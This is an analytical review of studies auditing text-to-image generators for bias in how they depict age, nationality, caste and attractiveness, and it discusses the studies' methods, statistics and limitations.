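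Men made up 48% of the people of unspecified age and 67% of the older people, although most people over 65 worldwide are women. The White share was 30% among people of unspecified age and 51% among older people, while the Asian share was 30% and 18%. LLaVA labelled 9% of the people of unspecified age Black, but none of the older people. At the same rate, there would have been about 65 older Black people in the 728 images.

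In August 2024, a few months before that study, Linares-Lanzman and Rosales (2024) ran a similar test in *Latet anguis in herba* on 808 Midjourney images, also using LLaVA-1.6 to label them. Men made up 70% of the older people, almost the same as in the later study, but 90% of the older people were White, compared with 51% in the later study. A constant error in LLaVA's labels could not explain this difference, since it would affect both studies. Midjourney may have changed between the two, and the later study also applied a style filter, built from a selection of photorealistic images, that may have altered the faces. Any exact figure for the race of Midjourney's older people therefore holds only for the version and settings tested.

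### Do old people look sad?

Martens and colleagues found that positive, neutral and negative expressions did not differ significantly in frequency in either year. These results do not support their claim that DALL-E 2 favoured negative emotions such as anger and frustration.

The most careful evidence on expressions comes from *Biases in an artificial intelligence image-generator's depictions of healthy aging and Alzheimer's* (Osinga, Jintaganon and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated 528 portraits with each of DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6, using prompts for an older or elderly person, for a person with dementia or Alzheimer's disease, and for a person with no age or illness specified. An outside researcher renamed the files so that the four judges could not tell which prompt or product an image came from. The judges compared each face with standard photographs of basic emotions and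 agreed 82% of the time. They could still see which faces were old, so their own stereotypes could have influenced them.

Two other studies used software to judge the expressions. For *Art, aging, and artificial intelligence*, Allen, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran Amazon's Rekognition image-analysis service on 465 Midjourney images. The prompts, described in the team's earlier abstract, *Age Bias in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), combined 19 keywords related to the social exclusion of older adults with "old person" or "young person". Linares-Lanzman and colleagues used LLaVA and Midjourney's Describe tool, which wrote a caption for each image. The table compares older people with young people for the Rekognition results and with people of unspecified age for the rest.

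| Generator | Judge | Measure | Older people | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | Four researchers | Positive expression | 36.9% | 12.4% |
| | | Negative expression | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Midjourney 6 | Four researchers | Negative expression | 12.8% | 7.5% |
| Midjourney | Rekognition | Smiling | 16% | 6% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | LLaVA | Positive expression | 25% | 46% |
| | Describe tool | Uses of "smiling" | 134 | 76 |

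DALL-E 3's older people looked happier than the other people it generated. The gap in negative expressions for Midjourney 6 is small enough to be due to chance. The last two rows describe the same pictures but contradict each other, since LLaVA found fewer happy faces among the older people while the Describe tool used "smiling" more often for them. At least one of the two tools is unreliable on old faces. Human evaluators could settle the question by rating a sample of the images.

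These results don't show a general tendency to make old people look unhappy, but naming an illness does have a clear effect. When the prompt included dementia, 34.2% of the people in DALL-E 3's images and 23.2% of those in Midjourney's had negative expressions. The exact wording may matter too, since people in DALL-E 3's images looked less unhappy for prompts with the phrase "living with Alzheimer's disease" than for those with "with dementia". But Osinga and colleagues generated only 16 images for each version of a prompt and did not test this difference statistically.

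### Darker pictures, warmer clothes

Allen and colleagues found that Midjourney's pictures of older people were darker and less sharp than those of younger people. On Rekognition's scales, brightness averaged 46.5 for older people and 60.5 for younger people, and sharpness averaged 58.6 and 72.6. The same keywords about exclusion applied to both groups, so they may have made all the scenes gloomier but cannot explain the gap.

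Linares-Lanzman and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction in pictures of everyday activities. Pictures of older people were about 11% dimmer, and those of older women were slightly dimmer than those of older men. The team asked LLaVA to rate brightness, although it can be calculated exactly from the pixels. Still, two teams using different prompts and software agree, so Midjourney, at least, probably does make pictures of older people darker. The researchers see this as a sign of negative attitudes, but it could also come from the portrait photography convention of using low side lighting to bring out the texture of an old face.

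The clothes differed as well. The Describe tool's captions mentioned T-shirts 222 times for people of unspecified age and 105 times for older people. Mentions of sweaters rose from 46 to 130, and mentions of scarves from none to 16. Linares-Lanzman and colleagues interpret the clothes as signs of vulnerability and personal neglect, but the clothes are weak evidence for that. Older people have hairstyles too, so it is more telling that the captions mentioned hairstyles only 5 times for them, compared with 65 times for people of unspecified age.

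Some products may portray older women as carefully groomed rather than neglected. *The Digital Mirror* found that Ideogram gave older professional women more jewellery, visible make-up and curled hair than younger ones. Many of the older women also smiled kindly, and they looked much alike.

### Sitting down and switched off

Several teams report that generated older people seem passive. Linares-Lanzman and Rosales describe older people sitting in their rooms looking tired or frustrated, while younger people stand in brighter, messier rooms. In the later study, Linares-Lanzman and colleagues describe older people as slightly hunched and often shown in close-up, while younger people appear at a distance, upright and busy. These descriptions are the researchers' impressions, without counts.

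Osinga and colleagues counted the people shown sitting in portraits by DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6. In DALL-E 3's portraits, 88 people were sitting when the prompt asked for an older person, compared with 8 when it gave no age. In Midjourney 6's, nobody was sitting in either case. But most of the portraits showed too little of the body to judge posture, and the evaluators recorded nobody as standing in any image. DALL-E 3 also showed more of the body in its pictures of older people, so the extra sitters may partly reflect wider framing. The evaluators found no canes, walkers or hearing aids in any of the 1,056 portraits, so these two products did not use medical equipment to signal age. A cane would usually be outside the frame of a headshot, but a hearing aid could be visible.

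Evidence on technology is more limited. Allen and colleagues interpreted a random sample of 76 of their Midjourney images and found younger people with digital devices and bright clothes, and older people with worn objects and vintage clothing. In *Designed to exclude?*, De Ninno, Melis and Belotti (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, which used DALL-E 3 to make its images, for 108 pictures of people using technology. The prompts were in Italian, did not mention age, and ranged from listening to sport on the radio to investing in cryptocurrency.

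Most of the characters in the pictures were young men. The few older characters were mostly men in their forties or fifties and tended to appear with a paper book, a diary or a radio. Only one looked over 60, a man reading a newspaper beside a voice assistant. No picture had an older woman as its main character.

De Ninno and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to explain its choices. It replied that investing in cryptocurrency suggests someone young and "tech-savvy", which sounds ageist. The pictures are better evidence than these explanations, because a chatbot can produce a plausible reason for any picture after the fact, and it doesn't always describe the picture correctly. ChatGPT described one man doing yoga as a woman of 30 to 40, and justified this with the demographics of yoga classes. However, 108 images from one product are too few for precise percentages.

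### Ages and people that are missing

Midjourney seems to portray people as young or old, but rarely as middle-aged. In the study of 91 activities, when the prompt gave no age, 85% of the people looked under 35 and only 2% looked 45 to 54. Almost nobody looked 55 to 64, whether the prompt asked for "a person" or "an older person", although about 13% of the world's adults are in that age group. LLaVA may just avoid assigning that label, which could be checked by testing it on photographs of people in their late fifties. Sojib and colleagues found a similar gap in text. Characters were mostly young adults when the prompt gave no age, and middle-aged protagonists were largely absent.

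People over 80 do appear when users ask for older people. LLaVA classified 26% of Midjourney's older people as over 80, slightly above their share of the world's over-65s, which the researchers put at about 21%. But Novikov and colleagues stopped at 78, and nobody seems to have measured how accurately a generator depicts a person of 85 or 95. All the pictures in these studies also come from products and models that now have successors, and there seems to be no comparable audit of the newest generators.

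There is even less evidence about older women from outside the West. Osinga and colleagues did not record race. Martens and colleagues and Linares-Lanzman and colleagues did, but they give separate totals for race and sex, so nobody can work out how many older Asian women there were. Novikov and colleagues used prompts that name nationality, age and sex together, but with 212 nationalities and 30 ages, each combination gets about one image per generator. That comes to about four pictures of Nigerian women in their seventies.

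## How accurately do they portray people from outside the West?

When a prompt names a nationality or an ethnic group, text-to-image models usually depict people they would otherwise leave out. Novikov and colleagues found that the apparent ages of these people are also about right. Members of the groups depicted mostly complain about other things. The people in a set of images may look too similar, wear festival clothes while jogging, or live in huts when the prompt named a capital city.

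### Faces that look too much alike

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, measured how alike faces in the same racial group look when generated by Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open model from 2023. They generated 1,000 images for each of six racial groups and used a face-recognition network to turn each face into a vector. They then calculated each face's average cosine similarity to the other 999 in its group. Ghosh and Caliskan also used cosine similarity, but with vectors from CLIP. White faces were the most varied, with the lowest average similarity. Middle Eastern faces were the least varied, with a mean of 0.61, and Latin American faces had a mean of 0.54.

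The network was trained to recognise people from millions of photographs, many of them of celebrities. Its vectors should therefore depend mainly on facial features and less on lighting or background, which makes it more suitable than CLIP for this task. The software also cropped each image to the face, so clothes have little effect on the vectors. The researchers' description of the Middle Eastern men as nearly all bearded, brown-skinned and in traditional dress comes instead from looking at a random sample of the images, which they admit was very small.

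A low average similarity can hide repeated faces. Suppose a generator could draw only ten different men and drew each of them 100 times. If any two of the men had a similarity of 0.3, each image would have 99 exact copies and 900 moderately similar faces, so its average similarity would be (99 × 1 + 900 × 0.3) / 999, or about 0.37. By this measure, the set would be far more varied than SDXL's Middle Eastern faces, although it contains only ten people. Counting near-duplicates would reveal the repetition.

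A more serious limitation is that AlDahoul and colleagues compared the generated groups only with one another, not with real people. If the network was trained on more White faces than Middle Eastern ones, it may be better at telling White faces apart, and photographs of real Middle Eastern people would then also score as more alike. Running the same calculation on photographs of real people would show how much of the 0.61 comes from the network.

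To try to remedy this, they retrained SDXL on about 16,000 photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of varied portraits, after labelling each face by race with their own classifier. The retrained model, SDXL-Div, produced more varied faces for every group. Mean similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern faces and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latin American ones. The same network measured similarity for both models, so most of that drop probably reflects a real lack of variety in SDXL's faces. Some of it could come from the photographs' more varied angles and lighting, which always have some effect on face-recognition networks' similarity scores.

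The researchers did not report how similar the photographs were to one another, which would be the natural target, so it is unknown what share of the missing variety SDXL-Div restored. The labels may also have limited the gain. If the classifier labeled a pale, clean-shaven Lebanese man as White, his photograph could not have taught the model anything about Middle Eastern men. Still, the remedy takes few resources, and the sameness it reduces can affect viewers' beliefs. In the team's survey experiment, seeing six bearded men raised Americans' estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards.

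Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, extended this approach to three newer models, using both CLIP and face-recognition vectors. They generated 100 images for each of 150 prompts that named an occupation, a surname or a place in the United States, and also measured skin tone. Google's Imagen 4 Fast produced lighter and more uniform skin than Flux Schnell or Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Stable Diffusion had the widest range of skin tones, but its racial mix was furthest from the U.S. census. Because the categories and census figures are American, the results are weak evidence of how these models depict people in Lagos or Dhaka.

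### What South Asians saw in 2023

A similarity score cannot show whether a face, a sari or a street looks right to someone who knows the place. For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh suggested prompts. The researchers built 120 prompts from these suggestions and ran each on two of four generators, all now obsolete. The participants then discussed the results in focus groups and described three main problems.

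Sometimes the generators did not depict the subject at all. The prompt "Heer Ranjha", the title of a Punjabi love story about a couple from the countryside, produced a man dressed like a north Indian monarch, without Heer. The generators also failed completely to imitate the styles of famous South Asian painters, though they imitated Monet and Picasso well.

In other cases a dominant culture replaced the one in the prompt. Some pictures of children eating street food in Varanasi, an Indian city, showed white children. Participants also described models defaulting to dominant groups within South Asia. "South Asian family" produced clothes that Pakistanis and Bangladeshis recognised as Indian, a prompt about Bangladesh's Language Day produced Hindi text, and "Indian women" produced upper-caste women from the north. A set of pictures could therefore leave out Bangladeshis even if an American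 auditor saw no white faces in it.

The third problem was that the pictures repeated outsiders' stereotypes. In pictures of a political protest in Pakistan, every man wore a shalwar kameez (a long shirt over loose trousers) and most wore prayer caps, although many Pakistani men wear Western clothes. Pictures of daily life in Peshawar showed a dusty street with a few rickshaws. Pictures of Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, showed dirt and hardship but none of their songs or dances.

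These results show what can go wrong, but not how often. Participants saw four images per prompt, chosen by the researchers. All participants spoke English and 17 of the 36 were academics, so the group was probably skewed towards the urban upper class. This may have made them more irritated by poverty in the pictures than poorer people would be. The group's makeup may also have hidden some faults, since participants from an oppressed caste described the Dalit stereotypes in detail, while other Indian participants did not mention them.

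### Eight countries judge their own pictures

In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) set out to build a checklist for scoring cultural accuracy. In workshops in spring 2025, 34 people from many countries persuaded them not to, arguing that no universal test could work and that members of a culture should judge pictures of it. Including the later evaluation, the project involved 59 people from 19 countries.

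The team generated 312 images with Google's Gemini app by running 13 prompts three times for each of eight countries: Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. The prompts covered subjects such as a person, a family, a breakfast and a birthday party. A researcher from each country and two or three compatriots wrote down what they expected to see, rated every image, and then discussed the set.

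The evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images, and considered half of those demeaning. Clothes were a common complaint, with five groups saying the outfits were too colourful, too heavily patterned or out of fashion. The models also mixed up neighbouring cultures. Kazakhs found Uzbek, Mongolian and Russian elements in pictures of Kazakhstan, and Koreans found Chinese and Japanese elements in pictures of Korea.

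Western countries were stereotyped as well. Pictures of Irish birthday parties had the leprechaun hats and shamrocks of St Patrick's Day. Stereotypes of Switzerland and Uganda may be equally inaccurate, but the Ugandan ones do more harm. The Swiss group judged all of its pictures stereotyped but none demeaning, because they showed the idealised Switzerland that the country advertises to tourists. The Ugandan group called 60% of its pictures demeaning. Even prompts for Kampala, the capital, produced rural scenes and poor people, which one evaluator feared would put tourists off.

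Nigerian evaluators called only 3% of their country's pictures demeaning, a twentieth of the Ugandan rate. Gemini's pictures of Nigeria may have been less demeaning, or the Nigerian evaluators may have been more lenient. Each group rated only pictures of its own country, so the study cannot distinguish these explanations. Having every group also rate a shared set of pictures would help.

People from the same country also disagreed with each other. Kiden and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Averaged over all questions, alpha ranged from 0.53 in the Pakistani group to −0.06 in the Nigerian group. The Nigerian group's alpha was 0 on whether a picture was demeaning, but this exaggerates their disagreement. If only 3% of answers are "yes", two people answering at random at that rate will agree about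 94% of the time, so alpha can be near 0 even when most of their answers match.

The disagreements within each group are more informative. In the Nigerian group, both men were satisfied with one picture of "a person in Nigeria", but the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found it demeaning. In the South Korean group, only the youngest evaluator objected to pictures that gave people double eyelids, a feature tied to the country's strict beauty standards. The one German-speaking Swiss evaluator was the only one who noticed that some "Swiss" costumes were Bavarian.

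The exact percentages may also be unreliable. Images from similar prompts sometimes looked suspiciously alike, perhaps because the app reused earlier results, so the three repetitions may not have been independent. The app also changed some details when the researchers downloaded an image. Evaluators who have just listed the stereotypes they expect may find them more readily. These problems are unlikely to fully account for a figure as high as 75%, but 16 outside evaluators are too few to rank countries.

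### National dress for football

Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, conducted a larger audit of clothes in images from newer commercial products. He prompted OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview (also known as Nano Banana Pro) for people from 206 countries doing five everyday activities, which gave 2,060 images, one per country, activity and model. South Sudan, Sudan and Myanmar are missing because OpenAI's service blocked prompts naming them.

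Alsudais checked each image by hand for traditional dress and, in the two sports, for clothes impractical to play in. The table combines both models, except for the last column, which covers only DALL-E 3. OpenAI's service rewrites prompts before DALL-E 3 receives them, and the column gives the share of rewritten prompts that contained the word "traditional".

| Activity | Traditional dress | Impractical clothes | "Traditional" in rewritten prompt |
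|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking at home | 44.7% | – | 88.5% |
| Drinking coffee in a café | 42.5% | – | 31.5% |
| Playing football | 23.3% | 18.0% | 4.3% |
| Jogging | 19.4% | 13.8% | 10.1% |
| Working on a laptop at home | 12.1% | – | 1.0% |

Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the images overall, but in 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% of those for South Asia. In Gemini's images of couples cooking, 19 of the 21 couples from the Middle East and North Africa wore traditional dress.

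Nobody knows the true share of people who wear traditional dress in these situations. In some Gulf countries, plenty of men wear a robe to a café, so 70% is not necessarily wrong. A robe on a football pitch is a clearer mistake, so the column on impractical clothes is stronger evidence. The "traditional" label was also broad, since a football picture counted if even one spectator wore national dress.

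Gemini, the newer model, showed traditional dress in slightly fewer images than DALL-E 3 (25.7% against 31.1%), but how often it did so depended more on the region. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.50 for Gemini and 0.37 for DALL-E 3. Impractical sports clothes appeared in 18.2% of Gemini's images and 13.6% of DALL-E 3's, a difference that could be chance. So Gemini was not clearly better for the countries affected by these problems.

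Prompt rewriting may be one reason DALL-E 3 shows people in traditional dress. The word "traditional" appeared in half of the rewritten prompts that produced traditional-dress images, compared with 17% of the others. Part of this link must come from the activities shown, because rewritten cooking prompts use the word to describe food as well as clothes. The word also cannot be the whole cause, because the other half of the traditional-dress images came from prompts without it. Generating the same images with "traditional" deleted from the prompts would properly test its effect.

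Automatic scoring may also hide the problem. Alsudais had three models, CLIP, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini, score how well each image matched its prompt. On average, all three gave higher scores to images with traditional dress and to images with impractical clothes. When he removed the country from the text, the preference for traditional dress disappeared or reversed for ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini, but not for CLIP. A plausible reason is that a robe is the clearest sign of Oman in a picture of a jogger. But a developer who uses such scores to measure prompt fidelity will count clichéd images as successes.

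The models have a similar problem with Indigenous peoples in rich Western countries. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) found that pictures of Indigenous people from the United States and Australia kept including feathered headgear, even when the prompt asked for a different kind. A more careful prompt would therefore not have been enough to avoid the stereotype.

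### What a surname brings with it

Stereotypes can also appear when the prompt names no group. In India, a surname often indicates caste, a hereditary ranking that began in Hindu society and also exists among South Asian Muslims and Christians. *Beyond Categories of Caste* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2026) used only personal names in its prompts. An earlier audit of Stable Diffusion, *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators* (2024), had named castes directly, with prompts such as "a front-facing photo of a Dalit person from India".

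They chose 16 names, some typical of upper or lower castes, some with surnames common to both, and some without a surname. In December 2025 they had Gemini 2.5 Flash Image depict each person, and every pair, in six areas of life, including eating, studying, working and praying. One image of each person and two of each of the 120 pairs made 256 images per area and 1,536 in all.

Some generated images portrayed people differently depending on the caste their names suggested. A woman with an upper-caste name stood smiling in a clean street full of flowers, while a man with a lower-caste name wore worn-out clothes and held a broom in a dirty street. Images of studying showed the woman in a library with an electronic device and someone without a surname on a bench in a bare classroom. When the prompt asked for two people eating, the upper-caste woman often ate at home and the other person outdoors.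 One street had a banner reading "Bhangi Colony", after a caste long confined to cleaning work. Hindu gods and forehead marks also appeared, although nothing in the prompts called for them.

The examples are striking, but Singh and colleagues do not count how often each pattern occurred. They wrote detailed notes on only a subset of the images, and they knew which name went with each image. Some of their interpretations would also be hard to disprove. The images sometimes showed people without a surname doing lowly work and sometimes showed them doing no work at all, and the researchers treat both as signs of the caste order. The names also came from different regions and religions, which could explain some settings, such as a Christian in a fishing village on the Kerala coast.

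A blind test would be more convincing. If people who had not seen the surnames could sort the pictures into upper and lower caste much better than chance, the surnames must be affecting the images. Another team would have to choose its own surnames, because the researchers kept theirs secret so that nobody could use them against the people who bear them.

### Faithful to what?

Some of these faults are plain errors, such as presenting a Bavarian costume as Swiss or Bangladesh's Language Day as a celebration of Hindi. The South Asian participants in 2023 expected accuracy for subjects with an established appearance, such as Indira Gandhi or the Badshahi Mosque in Lahore, but said that no single picture of "a South Asian family" could be correct.

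A country has no average look that a generator could copy to portray ordinary people accurately. If 40% of a country's women covered their hair, a generator that always drew the most common appearance would show every woman bareheaded. Each picture would be realistic, but women who cover their hair would never appear. Only a large set of pictures can get such a proportion right, and a user who wants one illustration never sees the set. For most details of dress and housing, there are also no reliable statistics to compare the set with.

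Leaving out every cultural marker would not satisfy people either. One Indian participant complained that pictures of Varanasi could have shown any small town. The Pakistani who disliked the dusty street in Peshawar wanted more local detail, such as the city's old frescoes and woodwork. These participants objected to the choice of markers, which looked to them like a tourist's. Other Pakistanis accepted headscarves in pictures of Eid, a religious festival, but objected to seeing them in every picture of Muslim women.

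Members of a group may also disagree about whether an accurate picture is a good one. In one of Kiden and colleagues' workshops, participants looked at a picture of children with technology in a Congolese village. A South African woman thought it reflected everyday life in rural Africa, but the children's orderly rows reminded a British participant of charity appeals. Both could be right, because the first woman was comparing the picture with village life and the second with other pictures she had seen of African children.

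*Measuring Preferred Representation* takes a different approach and asks communities how they want to look.

For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers worked with three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. Each had already compiled a library of 400 photographs showing its members as they wished to be seen. A representative of each organisation then rated generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a separate model on each set of ratings. These models matched the representatives' judgements significantly better than CLIP-based scores or off-the-shelf AI models did.

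The Kenyan organisation for people with impaired vision wanted pictures of blind students in education and careers, because many Kenyans think that schooling blind children is pointless. Accuracy was openly not the standard, and such pictures may show more opportunity than most blind Kenyans now have. That is the purpose of using them in an awareness campaign, but it would be misleading in a news report on blind people's access to schools.

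Relying on one representative also raises the question of who speaks for a group. The researchers reply that the representatives had first spent a long time building agreement among members. This answer is reasonable for an organisation with a clear membership, but much less so for a country. A panel of "Indians" could easily consist of upper-caste city dwellers who, like some participants in 2023, would not notice what was wrong with a picture of a Dalit family.

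Some people would rather not be depicted at all. A Pakistani participant in *AI's Regimes of Representation* doubted that generators could ever be fair and wondered whether it was better to opt out. In Kiden and colleagues' workshops, one participant proposed that generators decline to depict small communities that do not want their data used. But another, from Myanmar, had tried almost every product he could find to make pictures of Rohingya people and culture, and was upset that none got the faces right.

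## Are generated faces more attractive than real ones, and which groups gain most?

A generated face can look the right age and nationality and still be much more attractive than most of the people it represents. Alvero and colleagues ran the largest audit of attractiveness so far, using human raters and three automatic scores. The human ratings often conflicted with the automatic scores.

### Twenty-seven generators and 550 raters

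The 27 generators date from 2022 to 2026 and range from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8. Each received the same kind of prompt, such as "Generate an image of a Nigerian female doctor", which also asked for the person to face the camera. None of the prompts mentioned looks. They combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with two sexes and eight occupations, and each generator produced five images per combination. Further prompts left out the label, the sex or the occupation, bringing the total to 51,300 faces.

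The researchers compared these faces with 89,435 photographs of real people from six research collections. Two of the automatic scores come from neural networks trained to predict people's ratings of photographs, one on the SCUT-FBP5500 (SCUT) dataset and the other on MEBeauty. The third, CelebA/SwinFace, comes from a network that labels celebrity photographs with attributes such as "attractive", and the researchers treat it as a secondary check.

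Averaged across the generators, generated faces scored 1.23 standard deviations above the photographs on SCUT, 0.94 on MEBeauty and 0.43 on CelebA/SwinFace. If scores follow a bell curve, the SCUT gap puts the average generated face above roughly 89% of the photographed ones. But not every generated face scored high, and their scores varied more than the photographs' did, with 1.5 times the variance on SCUT and 2.8 times on MEBeauty.

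For the human ratings, 550 U.S. adults scored 760 generated faces and 614 photographs for attractiveness on a scale from 1 to 7, with about 20 ratings per image. They saw only an oval of each face, without hair, clothes or background. The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with at least ten rated images scored higher, by between 0.34 points (Stable Diffusion 3) and 2.06 points (GPT Image 1.5), and even the smallest gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Sexual attraction doesn't explain the result. Men attracted to women rated generated men 0.85 points above photographed men, and women attracted to men rated generated women 1.37 points above photographed women.

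### More attractive than which photographs?

More than three quarters of the photographs come from FairFace, a collection of Flickr pictures with varied poses and lighting. The generated people faced the camera because the prompts specified this, so some of the gap could come from pose and picture quality. Alvero and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for each collection separately. The table gives the average gap in standard deviations, with negative numbers where the photographs scored higher.

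| Photographs | SCUT | MEBeauty | CelebA/SwinFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Face Database and extensions | 1.98 | 1.08 | 0.39 |
| IdenProf | 1.82 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| London Set | 1.52 | 0.70 | −0.22 |
| FairFace | 1.37 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| SCUT-FBP5500 | 0.48 | 0.18 | −0.98 |
| MEBeauty | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.78 |

The generated faces score higher on SCUT than the ordinary snapshots in FairFace, and the gap is even larger for the Chicago and London photographs, which are standardised portraits. Pose is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, although a plain laboratory portrait may flatter people less than a good snapshot. The gap almost disappears for MEBeauty, but researchers assembled that collection to study beauty, so it may contain unusually good-looking people.

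Age could also account for part of the human-rated gap, which is a simple difference between averages. Generators mostly produce young adults, and raters may prefer young faces. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) address this problem with a smaller experiment in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*. They took 32 photographs of White people in their twenties and thirties from the Chicago database and made an artificial face to match each one in age range, eye and hair colour and facial structure. They turned all 64 into greyscale ovals with neutral expressions. The 54 participants rated the artificial faces 4.58 out of 7 on average and the real ones 3.55.

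A gap of about one point therefore remains when age, pose, hair and colour are similar. The artificial faces came from Generated Photos, a website where users choose a face's traits from a list of settings, so the result may not apply exactly to images made from written prompts.

Alvero and colleagues also compared the generated faces with 14,917 profile photographs of professional fashion models. The fashion models scored higher on average, but 23% of all generated faces, and 37% of those from prompts for women, scored above the median fashion model. Each score is the average of the SCUT and MEBeauty scores, and no people rated the faces. MEBeauty scores women much higher than men, so the 37% is too high if the fashion photographs include many men.

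### Where people and software disagree

Some developers' newer releases seem to produce more ordinary faces by the automated scores, but the raters saw no such trend. In the table, the automated gap is averaged over the three scores and given in standard deviations, and the human gap is in points on the 7-point scale.

| Generator | Automated gap | Human gap (95% interval) | Images rated |
|---|---|---|---|
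| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.30) | 33 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 (1.25 to 1.89) | 20 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 (1.37 to 1.87) | 59 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 (1.84 to 2.29) | 37 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 (1.52 to 2.10) | 29 |
| Nano Banana Pro | −0.52 | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.58) | 49 |
| Nano Banana 2 | −0.01 | 0.62 (0.32 to 0.91) | 26 |
| PixArt-Sigma | 1.50 | 0.50 (0.13 to 0.88) | 31 |

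The human-rated rise from Midjourney v6 to v8 is too large to be chance, but the small fall from GPT Image 1.5 to 2 could be chance. The automatic scores differ on how much OpenAI's gap shrank. It fell from 1.33 to 0.74 on SCUT and from 0.87 to 0.05 on CelebA/SwinFace, but only from 1.24 to 1.15 on MEBeauty.

The software can also overrate a generator's faces. It ranks those from PixArt-Sigma, an open model from 2024, among the most attractive, but people rated them only half a point above photographs. Across all 23 generators, the published average gaps from the software and from human raters correlate at only about 0.27. On SCUT, consumer products score much closer to photographs than open models do (gaps of 0.72 and 1.49), yet the generator that people rated highest was a consumer product, GPT Image 1.5. Google's Nano Banana Pro scores close to photographs on both measures.

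Alvero and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that software trained on real photographs may miss what people find appealing in the newest synthetic faces. The choice of images could also explain part of the disagreement. The automated gaps use about 1,900 faces per generator, while people rated between 20 and 59 bare ovals from each generator in the table, and the mix of groups and occupations among those ovals may vary. The researchers also ran the software on the ovals, so they could check this explanation by calculating each generator's gap from the ovals alone.

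For now, the human ratings are better evidence than the automatic scores of how attractive people find these faces. A developer who relied on the automatic scores could wrongly conclude that newer releases have largely solved the problem. Human raters also influence the models, because developers tune generators on people's preferences. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) found that people ranking images for quality favour attractive faces.

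### The order of the groups

People rated generated faces as more attractive than photographs in all six broad racial and ethnic categories. Alvero and colleagues compare the groups using the automatic scores. Faces from prompts for White people have the highest average across generators and scores. The top of the ranking varies by score, but "Black", "Ethiopian" and "Nigerian" are the bottom three on every score, with "Nigerian" last.

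White faces scored higher than Nigerian and Black faces on both SCUT and MEBeauty in all 27 generators. After correction for multiple testing, the difference between White and Nigerian faces was significant in all 54 comparisons (27 generators, two scores each), and the difference between White and Black faces was significant in 46. The gap was about the same for doctors and lawyers as for cooks and construction workers.

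Prompting for a nationality instead of the broader group that includes it can lower or raise the attractiveness score of the generated faces. "Mexican" faces scored below "Hispanic/Latino" faces, but "Korean" faces scored above "East Asian" faces.

Newer releases have not reliably narrowed the racial gap. FLUX.1 dev's White faces scored 0.50 points above its Black faces on SCUT and 0.48 on MEBeauty. For its successor, FLUX.2, the gaps were 1.09 and 1.59. Over the same period, FLUX faces overall moved closer to photographs on all three automatic scores, so anyone who checked only average attractiveness would have seen progress and missed the wider racial gap.

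### Is the software biased against Black faces?

The ranking could come partly from the software. Alvero and colleagues' comparison with photographs of the same group removes any fixed penalty on Black faces. Let $G$ be a group's average score among generated faces and $P$ its average among photographs. The extra gain for White faces is

$$(G_{\text{White}}-P_{\text{White}})-(G_{\text{Black}}-P_{\text{Black}}).$$

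The first two columns of the table use each score's own scale (1 to 5 for SCUT), and the last column is in standard deviations.

| Score | White–Black gap, photographs | White–Black gap, generated faces | Extra gain for White faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| CelebA/SwinFace | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.46 |

A fixed penalty can't explain the whole gap. It could account for at most 0.23 of the 0.61-point gap on SCUT and about half of the gap on MEBeauty. CelebA/SwinFace scores White and Black people almost equally in photographs but still gives higher scores to White faces among the generated images.

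An independent test suggests that any such penalty is small. Hamel and Busch (2025), in *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors*, trained one network on SCUT-FBP5500 and another on MEBeauty, then applied both to the FairFace photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, White faces scored higher than Black faces by 0.02 with the first network and 0.03 with the second. They also ran the SCUT-trained network on the MEBeauty photographs, which have human ratings. It scored Black faces 0.04 higher than the raters did and White faces 0.03 higher, so compared with the raters it did not penalise Black faces relative to White ones. However, the raters could share a bias, and Alvero and colleagues used different networks.

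The check does not rule out the possibility that the software scores the same improvement differently in different groups. Suppose a generator gives Black and White faces equally smooth skin and equally regular features, but the software adds 1 point to the White faces for this and only 0.6 to the Black ones. White faces would then appear to gain 0.4 points more, even though the generator treated both groups alike.

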